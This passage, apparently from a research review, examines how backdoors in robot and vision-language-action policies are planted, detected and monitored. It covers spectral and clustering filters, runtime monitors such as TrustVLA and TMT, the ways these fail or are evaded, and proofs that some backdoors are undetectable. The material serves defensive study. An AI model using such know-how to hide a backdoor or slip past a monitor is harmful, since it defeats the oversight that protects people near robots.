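The poisoned data in both papers was mislabelled, which makes it easier to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test of spectral signatures on image classifiers in which the poisoned images looked correctly labelled. The defender knew which class was under attack. That class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defender flagged 135. Flagging 135 at random would have caught about 17 of the poisoned images. In most of the class pairs tested, spectral signatures caught none.

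The red-patch attack on Car Racing by Kalra and colleagues also leaves every label correct. Even if k-means had isolated the patched frames, the retraining test from activation clustering would probably pass them as clean, because a network that had never seen the patch would predict "gas" from the road, which matches the recorded action.

### How far the poison has to move the activations

A short calculation shows when the spectral method can work. Suppose that a fraction e of the examples is poisoned, and that the poison shifts their activations by a vector D without changing their spread. The overall mean then moves by eD. Clean examples now lie eD to one side of it on average, and poisoned ones (1 − e)D to the other. The shift therefore adds this much variance along D:

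(1 − e) × e²|D|² + e × (1 − e)²|D|² = e(1 − e)|D|²

Let V_D be the variance of clean activations along D, and V_max their variance in the direction where they vary most. The spectral method scores examples along the top direction only, so the poison has to make D the top direction:

e(1 − e)|D|² > V_max − V_D

|D| > √(V_max − V_D) / √(e(1 − e))

This is exact if D lies along one of the principal directions of the clean data. Otherwise, the top direction mixes D with ordinary variation, and the change is gradual.

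Attacks on robot policies can use very small values of e. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, to place a Lego brick with a real SO-101 arm. When they added three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones, the robot failed all 90 runs in which the instruction contained the trigger word, while its success rate without the word stayed at about 50%. With one poisoned episode, it succeeded in 6 of 90 triggered runs. An unpoisoned policy succeeded in only 25 of 90 runs with the trigger word, because the strange word was itself confusing.

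The table applies the formula to this attack and to earlier ones. It assumes that episodes are equally long.

| Poisoned examples | Share e | Required shift, as a multiple of √(V_max − V_D) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five of 50 episodes on an industrial arm | 10% | 3.3 |
| Red-patch frames among Car Racing's gas frames | 5% | 4.6 |
| The same frames among the whole dataset | 2.31% | 6.7 |
| Three of 323 episodes on the SO-101 arm | 0.93% | 10.4 |
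| One of 321 episodes on the SO-101 arm | 0.31% | 17.9 |

An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose the clean activations have a variance of 9 along the direction that tracks the arm's position and 1 along D. The gap is 8, and its square root is 2.83, so at 5% poison the shift must exceed 13. If the shift is 10, the poisoned frames lie ten standard deviations from the clean ones along D and would be obvious in a plot of the data along that direction. But the poison raises the variance along D only from 1 to 5.75, still below 9, so the spectral method scores the frames by arm position, where poisoned and clean frames look alike.

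Clustering with k-means has a similar weakness unless the defender first rescales the activations. The algorithm aims for the split that most reduces the variance within clusters. Separating the poisoned data from the clean data would reduce it by 4.75, but splitting the arm positions down the middle would reduce it by about 5.7 if they follow a normal distribution, so k-means would split the arm positions instead.

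The scores may not separate even if the top direction lines up with D. Tran and colleagues proved that they do separate if |D|² is at least 6σ²/e, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. This threshold is a shift of about 11σ at 5% poison and 16σ at 2.31%. The condition is sufficient, and their own experiments may have worked with smaller shifts.

The required shift also grows with the dataset if the number of poisoned episodes an attacker needs stays the same. Bühler and Schutera cite earlier work in which a roughly constant number of poisoned samples was enough to attack language models of very different sizes, but they leave open whether this holds for robot policies. If it does, a dataset 100 times larger would require a shift about ten times larger for the spectral method to find the same few episodes.

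### What is different about robot data

Most robot arms have continuous actions, so their demonstrations have no classes to examine. The defender can divide each action into ranges and treat each combination as a class. But with seven numbers per action and three ranges for each, there are 2,187 combinations, many of which would contain few frames or none. The defender can instead treat the whole dataset as one class. This lowers e, as in the drop from 5% to 2.31% above, and probably raises V_max, because the data then include the differences between reaching, gripping and placing.

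Without classes, poisoned demonstrations may also stop standing out. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method works because a classifier has to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs, which keeps poisoned stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs apart from real speed-limit signs. A policy with continuous actions doesn't have to sort frames into categories. If the attacker chooses an ordinary action, such as opening the gripper, the policy's last layer may place the poisoned frames close to clean frames in which the gripper opens.

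Many recent policies also predict a chunk of future actions at once. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), a study of attacks on SmolVLA, each chunk contains 50 actions. If an attacker alters a single action in a recording, up to 50 overlapping training chunks contain it, and the other 49 actions in each may be clean, so it is unclear which examples a filter should flag. SmolVLA also generates each chunk by refining random noise in several steps. The same observation gives different activations at each step, and the defender has to choose which to compare.

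Frames from the same episode are not independent examples. Bühler and Schutera cite a community collection with 10.6 million frames from 22,900 episodes, or about 460 frames per episode. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so one unusual but harmless episode can produce hundreds of similar activations that look like a cluster. Tran and colleagues' guarantee for finite datasets assumes independent examples, so the number of episodes would be a better measure of sample size than the number of frames.

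Harmless groups are common in robot data, since a new operator, a moved camera or a different table can each produce a small, distinct cluster. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) notes that datasets with several operators naturally contain many strategies, such as different ways to pick up a spoon. The merged-digit experiment offers little reassurance, because its classifier could ignore the difference between a 7 and an 8 that had the same label, while a policy that copies two operators with different grips has to represent both.

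### Tests on control policies

The most direct test is in *BAFFLE*, by Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022). They mainly studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded actions and rewards, but one of the nine algorithms they attacked was behaviour cloning. They poisoned 10% of the data for three simulated walking robots and a simulated car, all with continuous actions. To detect the poison, they treated all the data as one class, reduced the activations to three dimensions, and flagged any cluster with less than 35% of the examples.

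These results are for behaviour cloning, with the trigger present for 20 time steps. Return is the total reward in a run. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that were flagged.

| Task | Return without trigger | Return with trigger | Clustering precision | Clustering recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,544 | 699 | 8.2% | 5.6% |
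| Half-Cheetah | 4,174 | 2,296 | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Walker2D | 835 | 303 | 10.0% | 78.9% |
| Carla-Lane (driving) | 400 | 207 | 52.3% | 100% |

If 10% of the tested examples were poisoned, as in the training data, flagging examples at random would give a precision of 10%. Clustering did no better than that on any of the walking robots. Its recall on Walker2D was 78.9%, but a cluster with less than 35% of the data could not have both that recall and a precision of 10%, so the scoring probably differed from the paper's description.

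Spectral signatures did little better on the walking robots, although Gong and colleagues set the method to flag 1.2 times the true number of poisoned examples. Flagging that many at random would give a recall of about 12%. The actual recall for behaviour cloning was 0% on Hopper, 16.3% on Walker2D and 30.2% on Half-Cheetah.

The driving result is much more encouraging than the paper's overall conclusion that these defences are ineffective. Removing the cluster flagged as poisoned would have discarded every poisoned frame and roughly a tenth of the clean ones. Driving was the only task with camera images, and its trigger was a white patch. Gong and colleagues suggest that the patch was easier to detect because it differed so much from the surrounding pixels, whereas the walking robots' triggers were ordinary values of three sensor readings. The attack also replaced the recorded actions with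 bad ones, so the result may not hold for correctly labelled poison like the red patch in Car Racing.

*Stop-and-Go* (2020) divided actions into acceleration and deceleration before computing spectral scores. Its policy was trained by reinforcement learning to control a vehicle's speed in traffic. The test mixed 800 triggered samples with 80,000 genuine ones, and the triggered samples' scores still fell within the genuine range.

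Activation clustering failed on the same policy. The silhouette score was 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the clean data. Chen and colleagues, working with images and text, had suggested treating a score above 0.10 to 0.15 as a sign of poison. By that rule, a defender would have rejected clean driving data because it already formed two distinct groups.

The only reported test on a VLA is in the paper that introduced the ATAAT attack, where Chen, Long and colleagues applied activation clustering to OpenVLA on LIBERO. They report high false alarm rates, which they attribute to the variety of the robot's normal tasks. The argument about harmless groups predicts this result, but the researchers' main aim was to show that their attack works.

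*TrojanTO* (2025) studies policies that predict continuous actions from recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards. It found both methods largely ineffective against its attack, and fine-tuning worked best among the defences it tested. The attacker modifies the model after training and needs only about 0.3% of the data, so a filter would have very little poisoned data to detect.

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a test of spectral signatures on a VLA, or of either method on a diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise step by step. Studies of VLA backdoors more often test defences that work while the robot is running. Li and colleagues, for example, tried filtering instructions and adding noise to camera images.

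### Scoring whole episodes

A defender could avoid some of these problems by averaging the activations over each episode and looking for unusual episodes. Averaging removes much of the variation between frames but keeps the shift D if the attacker poisoned every frame of an episode. This approach would suit the five altered episodes on the industrial arms and the three on the SO-101 arm. It would do little against an attack like the one on Car Racing if the marked frames were scattered evenly across episodes, because every episode's average would then move by about the same small amount.

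Comparing episodes only with others from the same operator, camera and task would reduce harmless variation further. But if one contributor poisoned all of their episodes, comparing these only with each other would hide the poison. Nobody seems to have tested either version against a backdoor in a robot policy.

Researchers already score whole demonstrations for quality. *CUPID* (2025) runs the trained policy and estimates how much each demonstration helped or harmed its performance. It would probably miss a backdoor, because the trigger is absent from those runs. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) filters out individual observation-action pairs that don't fit the rest of the data. It is designed for faults such as jittery motor control, but might catch a crude attack. For instance, each poisoned episode on the SO-101 arm consists of one frozen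 observation and one constant action, and a simple script could find these episodes without looking at activations.

Work on data quality also suggests that many false alarms can be acceptable. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned π0.5 to open a microwave and got better policies after discarding the 40% of demonstrations they ranked lowest. A filter that removed all the poison along with a fifth of the clean data could therefore still be useful, if the lost demonstrations were redundant. But an activation filter tends to remove rare demonstrations, so, like pruning, it could make the robot lose a safety behaviour that it seldom needs.

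## Can activations expose a trigger while the robot is working?

A defender who finds nothing wrong with a policy before deployment can still monitor its activations while the robot is working. A monitor trained on normal activations may detect the change a trigger causes and stop the arm. A defender can do this with only the finished model, but the monitor must have access to the activations at every step and raise the alarm early enough to prevent harm.

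*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tested a simple monitor on an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so its results are only indirect evidence about robots that learn from demonstrations. The agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When certain lava squares form a cross, the backdoor makes the agent walk into the lava. The trigger consists of ordinary parts of the scene, so a filter that removes foreign objects from the image would not remove it. In the game Breakout, a missing brick worked as a trigger despite an earlier defence of that kind.

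Their detector works in four steps:

1. Run the agent through 10,000 episodes without the trigger and record its neurons' activations.
2. For each neuron, find a low value that only 2% of its activations fall below and a high value that only 2% exceed. The normal range lies between them.
3. While the agent works, count the neurons whose activations are outside their normal range.
4. Raise an alarm if the count passes a set limit.

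The detector needs a limit because each neuron's normal range is defined so that the neuron leaves it 4% of the time. In a 256-neuron layer like this agent's, about ten neurons would be out of range at a typical moment in a clean episode.

The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and raised a false alarm in 3% of clean ones. These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy a little, because Vyas and colleagues tried nine ways of setting the range and 80 limits for each, then reported the combination that best separated triggered from clean episodes. A real defender has no triggered episodes to use in making that choice. Vyas and colleagues also don't report how an agent without the backdoor responds to the cross, so part of the signal may come from the unusual layout. If so, other rare but harmless layouts could raise alarms too.

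Vyas (2025) calls the detector Neural Watchdog in a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and acknowledges that it was evaluated only in benchmark environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Newer monitors for reinforcement learning track the agent's behaviour instead of its activations. *PolicyGuard* (2026) fits a statistical model to normal sequences of states and actions and flags steps where the model is unusually uncertain. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) looks for shifts in a policy's action probabilities, but leaves continuous actions, which most robot arms use, to future work.

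### How many alarms would be real

The value of an alarm depends on how often triggers appear. Suppose that one episode in 10,000 contains a trigger. In a million episodes, a detector with the grid-world detector's error rates would produce:

- 92 real alarms, from 100 triggered episodes
- 29,997 false alarms, from 999,900 clean episodes

Only about 0.3% of the alarms would be real. A robot that does 1,000 runs a day would raise about 30 false alarms a day and meet a trigger about once every ten days. Its operators would probably stop checking the alarms long before a real one occurred.

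Catching the last 8% of triggered episodes would hardly change this. The false alarm rate matters far more, and would have to fall to about one in 11,000 clean episodes for half of the alarms to be real. The trigger rate of one in 10,000 episodes is only an assumption, and a robot under active attack would meet triggers more often. A false alarm that pauses the arm for a second is also much less disruptive than one that calls an engineer.

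### Measuring uncertainty patch by patch

TrustVLA, the monitor that Fu and colleagues built, is the most fully described attempt to do this on a VLA. OpenVLA divides the camera image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and represents each patch as a token, a list of numbers that the network's layers update one after another. At the end of the language backbone, an output layer turns a token into a score z_k for every entry k in the model's vocabulary. TrustVLA applies this output layer to the tokens at every depth of the network. For each token at each layer it computes

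E = Σ_k exp(z_k)

EU = V / (E + 2V)

where V is the size of the vocabulary, E is the total evidence and EU is the epistemic uncertainty. EU is close to 0 when the evidence is large and close to 0.5 when there is almost none. The formula adapts a method for classifiers, and Fu and colleagues treat the result as a warning signal, not as a true probability.

On a clean image, uncertainty varies from patch to patch. In the poisoned models that Fu and colleagues examined, the trigger made it nearly uniform. Under the formula, this could happen if the trigger multiplied the evidence at every patch by the same large factor. For example, two patches with evidence V and 4V have uncertainties of 0.333 and 0.167, a gap of 0.167. Multiplying the evidence at both patches by ten lowers the uncertainties to 0.083 and 0.024, which shrinks the gap to 0.060. At a hundred times the original evidence, the gap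 is 0.007.

Fu and colleagues prove that the variation must shrink if the trigger raises the evidence at all patches by roughly the same factor. Their measurements on BadVLA and INFUSE, two backdoors that a model supplier can plant, fit this pattern, but a backdoor does not have to work this way.

TrustVLA summarises the pattern in five statistics:

- the mean uncertainty over all tokens and layers
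- the lowest uncertainty at any token and layer
- the logarithm of the largest evidence at any layer
- the logarithm of the mean evidence in the late layers
- the spread of uncertainty across image patches in the first layer

The first two count as suspicious when they are low and the others when they are high. For each statistic q, clean runs provide a typical value c and a typical spread s. TrustVLA computes (q − c)/s, reverses the sign for the first two, and adds the five results to get a risk score R. Clean runs also set the threshold:

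τ = (a high quantile of R on clean runs) + λ × MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the clean scores and their median, and λ sets the safety margin. TrustVLA flags an image when R is greater than τ.

### From an alarm to a repaired image

Stopping the robot after an alarm would be enough to prevent many accidents. TrustVLA also tries to find the trigger, remove it from the image and let the robot carry on. The search uses attention, the weights that set how much each token draws on every other token:

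1. Compare the attention that each patch receives in the deep layers with what it receives on average across all layers. Keep the eight patches with the highest ratio.
2. Build small candidate regions from these patches, none larger than 16 of the 256 patches, or about 6% of the image.
3. Cover each region in turn and recompute R.
4. Reject any region that leaves R above τ. From the rest, choose one that gives a large drop in R for a small area.
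5. Fill the chosen region with plausible background, a technique called inpainting, and give the repaired image to the policy.

If no region passes, TrustVLA reports a possible attack and does not attempt a repair.

Attention alone would be a poor guide to the trigger, since a working policy also attends to the cup it is about to grasp. The covering test is meant to distinguish the trigger from the cup, because hiding the cup should not bring the risk score back to normal. In a comparison with 200 triggered runs per task set, the average success rate was 74.0% when attention alone guided the repairs and 88.4% with the full search.

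### Results on BadVLA and INFUSE

The main tests used poisoned OpenVLA models on the four LIBERO task sets. Each success rate in the table comes from 500 runs. VLA-ASR is the share of normal success that the trigger still removes while the defence is running.

| Backdoor and task set | Triggered runs detected | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | VLA-ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
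| BadVLA, Spatial | 500 of 500 | 98.2% | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| BadVLA, Object | 500 of 500 | 99.0% | 90.6% | 8.5% |
| BadVLA, Goal | 489 of 500 | 97.8% | 88.6% | 9.4% |
| BadVLA, LIBERO-10 | 500 of 500 | 92.8% | 84.0% | 9.5% |
| INFUSE, Spatial | 500 of 500 | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
| INFUSE, Object | 500 of 500 | 98.0% | 97.4% | 0.6% |
| INFUSE, Goal | 500 of 500 | 95.0% | 93.4% | 1.7% |
| INFUSE, LIBERO-10 | 500 of 500 | 92.4% | 86.6% | 6.3% |

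In total, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs with BadVLA and all 2,000 with INFUSE. It raised no alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. The average VLA-ASR fell from 100% to 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE.

Simpler defences did much worse. Heavy JPEG compression and random noise, applied to every image, both left VLA-ASR at 100% on all task sets. The noise also lowered BadVLA's clean success on LIBERO-10 from 94% to 85%. ΔW auditing, the weight reset described earlier, left most of the trigger's effect in place.

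Most of TrustVLA's remaining failures happened after detection. On LIBERO-10 it detected BadVLA's trigger in every run, but the robot still succeeded less often than it did without the trigger. When Fu and colleagues gave the system the trigger's location, average success with BadVLA's trigger rose from 90.2% to 96.1%, so a better search would recover most of the loss. The result on Goal is also less certain than it appears in the table, because success with the full search was only 74.0% in the 200-run comparison, against 88.6% in the main test. Fu and colleagues warn against comparing the two tests directly, but the gap is too large to be chance.

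No false alarms in 2,000 clean runs is a strong result, but it doesn't show that operators could trust an alarm. When an event never happens in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, which here is 0.15%. If the false alarm rate were that high and one run in 10,000 were triggered, only about 6% of alarms would be real. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take tens of thousands of clean runs.

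The tests on a physical robot were much smaller. A π0.5 policy poisoned with BadVLA controlled a six-joint arm, and the trigger was a purple wooden block. The table gives successes out of 30 runs.

| Task | Poisoned policy, no trigger | With trigger | With trigger and TrustVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 17 | 1 | 15 |
| Place and stack blocks | 28 | 1 | 24 |

TrustVLA restored most of what the policy could do without the trigger. Each task had only 30 runs, so the 95% intervals for the defended success rates are wide, at 33 to 67% for the strawberries and 63 to 90% for the blocks. Fu and colleagues don't report trigger-free runs with the defence on, so the false alarm rate for the real arm is unknown. In simulation with the defence on, the same type of policy had a VLA-ASR of 0.4% on Spatial tasks and 24.1% on LIBERO-10.

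### How many clean runs the threshold needs

A user who sets up a monitor for a new workplace has to record clean runs there, and a threshold set from only a few runs is unreliable. Fu and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds from small random sets of clean samples. The monitor always caught the triggered samples, but its false alarm rate depended heavily on how many clean samples were used to set the threshold.

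| Clean samples n | False alarm rate | 1/(n + 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 2.4% |

The last column shows the false alarm rate expected when the threshold is the highest score among the n clean samples. A new clean sample is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest and raising a false alarm. The measured rates follow this closely. By this rule, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would need about 10,000 clean samples.

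A wider safety margin could lower the rate with fewer samples, but the defender would have to guess at unrecorded clean scores. These tests used individual sets of measurements, so their rates are not directly comparable with the count of zero in 2,000 full runs.

Fu and colleagues also checked whether harmless changes to the image would raise an alarm. They put a white patch in one corner or a grey patch in the centre, each covering 10% of the image, and saw no alarms in 20 runs with each patch. This is some evidence that the monitor doesn't respond to every strange patch, although all 40 runs used the same task.

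### The cost of monitoring

TrustVLA computes its risk score every time the policy chooses an action. In clean runs this took 6 to 21 milliseconds on average, compared with 103 to 114 milliseconds for the policy itself, so a robot that can already run the model needs only modest extra computing time.

The search for a trigger is much slower. On Spatial tasks with BadVLA, the defence took 17.6 milliseconds per action in clean runs and 49.2 in triggered ones, where 7.5% of actions involved a search. If monitoring takes the same time in both cases, each search took about (49.2 − 17.6) / 0.075 = 421 milliseconds. The same calculation gives 340 to 410 milliseconds for the other task sets with complete records. An arm carrying something would have to hold still for about 0.4 seconds during the search, or keep moving on an action the system has already flagged as suspect.

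### Other backdoors and unfamiliar tasks

BadVLA and INFUSE both assume an attacker who controls the model's training. *TMT* (2026) reports a separate group's test of TrustVLA that also included two backdoors planted through poisoned demonstrations. GoBA makes the robot pursue the attacker's goal when a particular object is in view, and DropVLA makes the gripper open early when a red dot and the word "carefully" are both present. The researchers trained the detectors on normal behaviour from either all the tasks or only some of them, then tested them on tasks they had not seen.

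The group's detector is also called TMT, and the table compares it with TrustVLA. All rows except the last come from simulation with OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA.

| Backdoor | Tasks | TrustVLA: detected | TrustVLA: false alarms | TMT: detected | TMT: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadVLA | Familiar | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 1.6% |
| BadVLA | New | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
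| GoBA | Familiar | 18.6% | 22.2% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | New | 18.0% | 50.9% | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | Familiar | 10.0% | 21.9% | 100% | 1.3% |
| DropVLA | New | 0.4% | 0.4% | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| GoBA on a real arm | New | 0% | 8.3% | 100% | 0.0% |

TrustVLA did no better than random flagging against GoBA and DropVLA. With GoBA on new tasks, it flagged clean runs almost three times as often as triggered ones. Unfamiliar tasks can't be the main reason for the failure, because TrustVLA also failed on familiar ones. The group that ran this test used its own adaptation of TrustVLA and had a stake in the result, but the adaptation caught every BadVLA run, so it probably worked as intended.

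The more likely explanation is that BadVLA is unusually easy to detect from activations, because its training is designed to push the network's representations of triggered images away from those of clean images. ReDiffuser, a general method for judging confidence in robot plans, also caught every BadVLA run in the same tests. When a policy learns a backdoor from poisoned demonstrations, no training objective separates the representations in this way, and the policy may treat the trigger much like any other object that calls for a different action. TrustVLA's high detection rates are therefore weak evidence that it would catch a backdoor planted by an attacker who only contributes data.

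TMT's two parts both learn from clean runs. The first learns what the tokens entering the network's backbone normally look like. It mixes clean tokens X with random noise ε and trains a small network f to predict ε − X. The noise averages to zero, so with no noise added the best prediction is −X. The suspicion score is the mean squared value of X + f(X), which should be close to zero for familiar tokens and larger for unfamiliar ones. The second part learns how each layer normally changes the tokens and uses its prediction error as the score.

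The second part makes most of the detections on new tasks, but it can choose which pair of neighbouring layers to watch only after the first part has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task and the layer measurements have confirmed it. The results for new tasks therefore apply only when the defence has already detected the trigger once. Without that earlier detection, the defender would have to rely on the first part, which detected only 0.6% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs on new tasks.

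An alarm can also come too late. TMT measures delay in policy queries, each of which produces several actions. For DropVLA on new tasks, the delay averaged 5.7 queries in the runs TMT caught after the trigger appeared. This backdoor only has to open the gripper, so the robot may have dropped what it was carrying by then. For GoBA on new tasks, the delay averaged 0.3 queries, early enough to stop the robot before it carries an object to the wrong place.

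On the real arm, the trigger was an aubergine that made the robot pick up a knife instead of a carrot. TMT detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms, but a general novelty detector that used only the robot's physical state did equally well. The backdoor sent the arm somewhere it didn't normally go, so the test doesn't show that monitoring activations was necessary.

Once an alarm has revealed the trigger, the defender can use it to repair the policy. *TMT* tested this in a preliminary experiment by recording matching images with and without the trigger, then training the policy to give its normal action for both. With the trigger present, task success rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96% for the three backdoors, while success without it changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points. This repair needs images containing the trigger, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

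### Cleaning images without waiting for an alarm

A defence can also clean up every suspicious image without deciding whether an attack is under way. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, describe such a system, called Bera, from a research group that overlaps with TrustVLA's. It uses the tokens from the last layer of the policy's vision system. From clean, successful runs the defender computes the average token μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the tokens' numbers vary together. Bera scores each new token b by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

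s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

This score measures the distance from the average relative to the normal variation in each direction, so ordinary arm movement can't hide a trigger the way it can with spectral signatures. In the earlier numerical example, the trigger's shift of 10 would add 100 to the score, while a typical arm movement would add about 1.

Bera then sorts the image patches into six groups by the attention they receive in the middle and deep layers, and keeps the group with the most. Six matches the number of joints in the robot arm, although it isn't clear why joints should determine the number of groups. Bera treats a patch as part of a trigger only if it has both an unusual token and high attention. A separate network, trained to fill in missing parts of images, then redraws those patches.

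The tests used real robots, two policies and four tasks, with 30 trials per result. The trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the camera's view, and an attack succeeded if the robot performed the attacker's chosen unsafe action. Bera lowered attack success from 90–97% to 3–13%. Task success without the trigger fell by at most one run in 30.

The robot did not always complete the task, even when Bera prevented the unsafe action. When Bera was used with DexGraspVLA, one of the policies, the robot succeeded in an average of 74% of triggered trials, compared with 86% of clean trials. The best alternative tested, which hides random parts of the image and redraws them, reached 34%. Bera was less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which looks natural beside a drinks can. An attacker would probably prefer a trigger that fits the scene.

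The image filter that Zhang and colleagues built for FANUC and xArm industrial robots applies a simpler rule to the policy's attention. The filter learns from clean demonstrations which parts of the image contain the objects the robot is handling. If the policy attends strongly to something outside those parts, the filter masks it before the policy chooses an action, leaving the policy itself unchanged.

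On the screw-sorting task with the trigger present, the robot succeeded in all five runs with the filter. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the policy on clean data, the robot failed all five runs with each of the three amounts of data they tried. The filter was also fast enough for the work. In ten minutes on a desktop graphics card, the robot completed 32 task cycles with the filter and 31 without it. On a small onboard computer, it completed 29 with the filter and 32 without it.

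Five successes out of five prove less than they seem to. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a rate from a small sample, has a simple lower limit when every one of n runs succeeds. At 95% confidence it is

n / (n + 1.96²) = 5 / 8.84 = 57%

A stricter, exact method puts the limit at 48%. A filter that restored the task only 60% of the time would pass all five runs in about one experiment in 13. Raising the Wilson limit to 95% would require 73 successes in a row.

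The comparison with fine-tuning is better supported. If the two defences were equally good, a split as extreme as five successes out of five against none out of five would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. So the filter almost certainly beat fine-tuning in this setting, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about one half to nearly 100%. Zhang and colleagues also list one of the five filtered runs as a successful attack, without explaining how it could also count as a success for the robot. The robot may have dropped the screw and then picked it up again.

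### Triggers and attackers outside these tests

TrustVLA, Bera and the industrial filter repair only the camera image, not the instruction or the arm's posture. TrustVLA could in principle still raise an alarm when the trigger is in the instruction or posture, but its poor result on DropVLA, which combines a word with a visual mark, is not encouraging. TrustVLA's repair also assumes that the trigger is small and separate from the objects in the task. If the trigger is a change in the colour of the whole image, or the cup the robot has to pick up, TrustVLA can't safely paint over it. Fu and colleagues intend the system to stop the robot in these cases, but they don't report tests of this.

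An attacker who knows about a monitor can train the backdoor to look normal to it. *When Attention Betrays* and *TMT* report no tests of such an attack. Fu and colleagues ran a small test in which the attacker's training penalised any difference between triggered and clean images in the features that TrustVLA measures. They tried two penalty strengths on the Spatial tasks. Both backdoors still worked every time without the defence, and TrustVLA detected all 50 triggered runs of each, with no false alarms in 50 clean runs.

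This result shows that the most obvious way to evade TrustVLA isn't guaranteed to work. It is weak evidence for any broader claim, because Fu and colleagues tried only two penalties, and the model with the stronger penalty came from an earlier point in training. They also don't report how far either penalty moved the risk score towards normal.

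## Can inspecting a trained policy ever rule a backdoor out?

An inspection that looks for known signs of a backdoor can't rule one out, because the policy may have a backdoor that doesn't leave those signs.

The value of a clean report depends on the detector's error rates. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, showed that a few little-used neurons can hold a backdoor in an AI agent, and their detector caught 91.4% of altered models while wrongly flagging 9.7% of clean ones. Suppose that 1% of the models on a download site have a backdoor of this kind. If the detector passes a model, the chance that it has the backdoor falls to

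(0.01 × 0.086) / (0.01 × 0.086 + 0.99 × 0.903) ≈ 0.1%

That is a tenfold improvement. But if the detector flags another kind of backdoor no more often than clean models, a pass leaves the chance at 1%. The choice of test also matters for robots. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* reports backdoors in SmolVLA that escaped some detectors but not tests of the policy's behaviour, and backdoors in OpenVLA that escaped all three defences tried.

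A better detector might seem to be the answer. For some networks, however, cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can exist.

### The 2022 theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who pays an outside firm to train a classifier, such as a bank that orders a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on the bank's test data, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. The firm is the attacker, and it controls how the model is trained and supplies the finished model.

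To define "undetectable", let h be a model from an honest firm and h̃ one from a dishonest firm. A detector D receives a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. Its advantage is

| Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1] |

The detector in the download-site example has an advantage of 0.914 − 0.097 = 0.817, compared with zero for random guessing. A backdoor is undetectable if every detector with limited computing power has an advantage close to zero. "Limited" means the detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A detector with unlimited time might still succeed, just as someone with unlimited time could break most encryption.

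Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any classifier can be given a backdoor that no efficient detector can find if it can only submit inputs and read outputs. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography needs the same assumption. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who can read the weights would easily find this backdoor.

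The white-box result is stronger, because the detector also gets the architecture, every weight and the training data. It covers only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer whose weights the training program draws at random and never adjusts:

- For random Fourier feature networks, which use cosine activations, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on the same problems.
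- For networks with ReLU activations, which turn negative values into zero, it assumes that finding a planted clique is hard. This is a group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden in a large random network.

Spectral signatures can't detect these backdoors without also solving one of those problems. Checking the training data and the training program wouldn't help either, because the dishonest firm can use both as agreed and tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a user could demand proof that the firm did the training correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the source of the random numbers.

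They also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves the network and its backdoor unchanged. But a robot's owner would probably notice, because further training couldn't teach the policy the owner's tasks.

The theorem establishes less about how much power the secret key gives the attacker. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that for the cosine network, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's. The model would then be unsafe even without a backdoor.

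The white-box theorem rules out an efficient inspection method that works on every network, because such a method would also have to work on these two kinds. A VLA has many layers, and training adjusts most of their weights, so the theorem doesn't show that a backdoor can be hidden this well in one.

### Proofs for deeper networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the white-box guarantee to trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, which many VLAs use to process images. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, and three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across the experiments.

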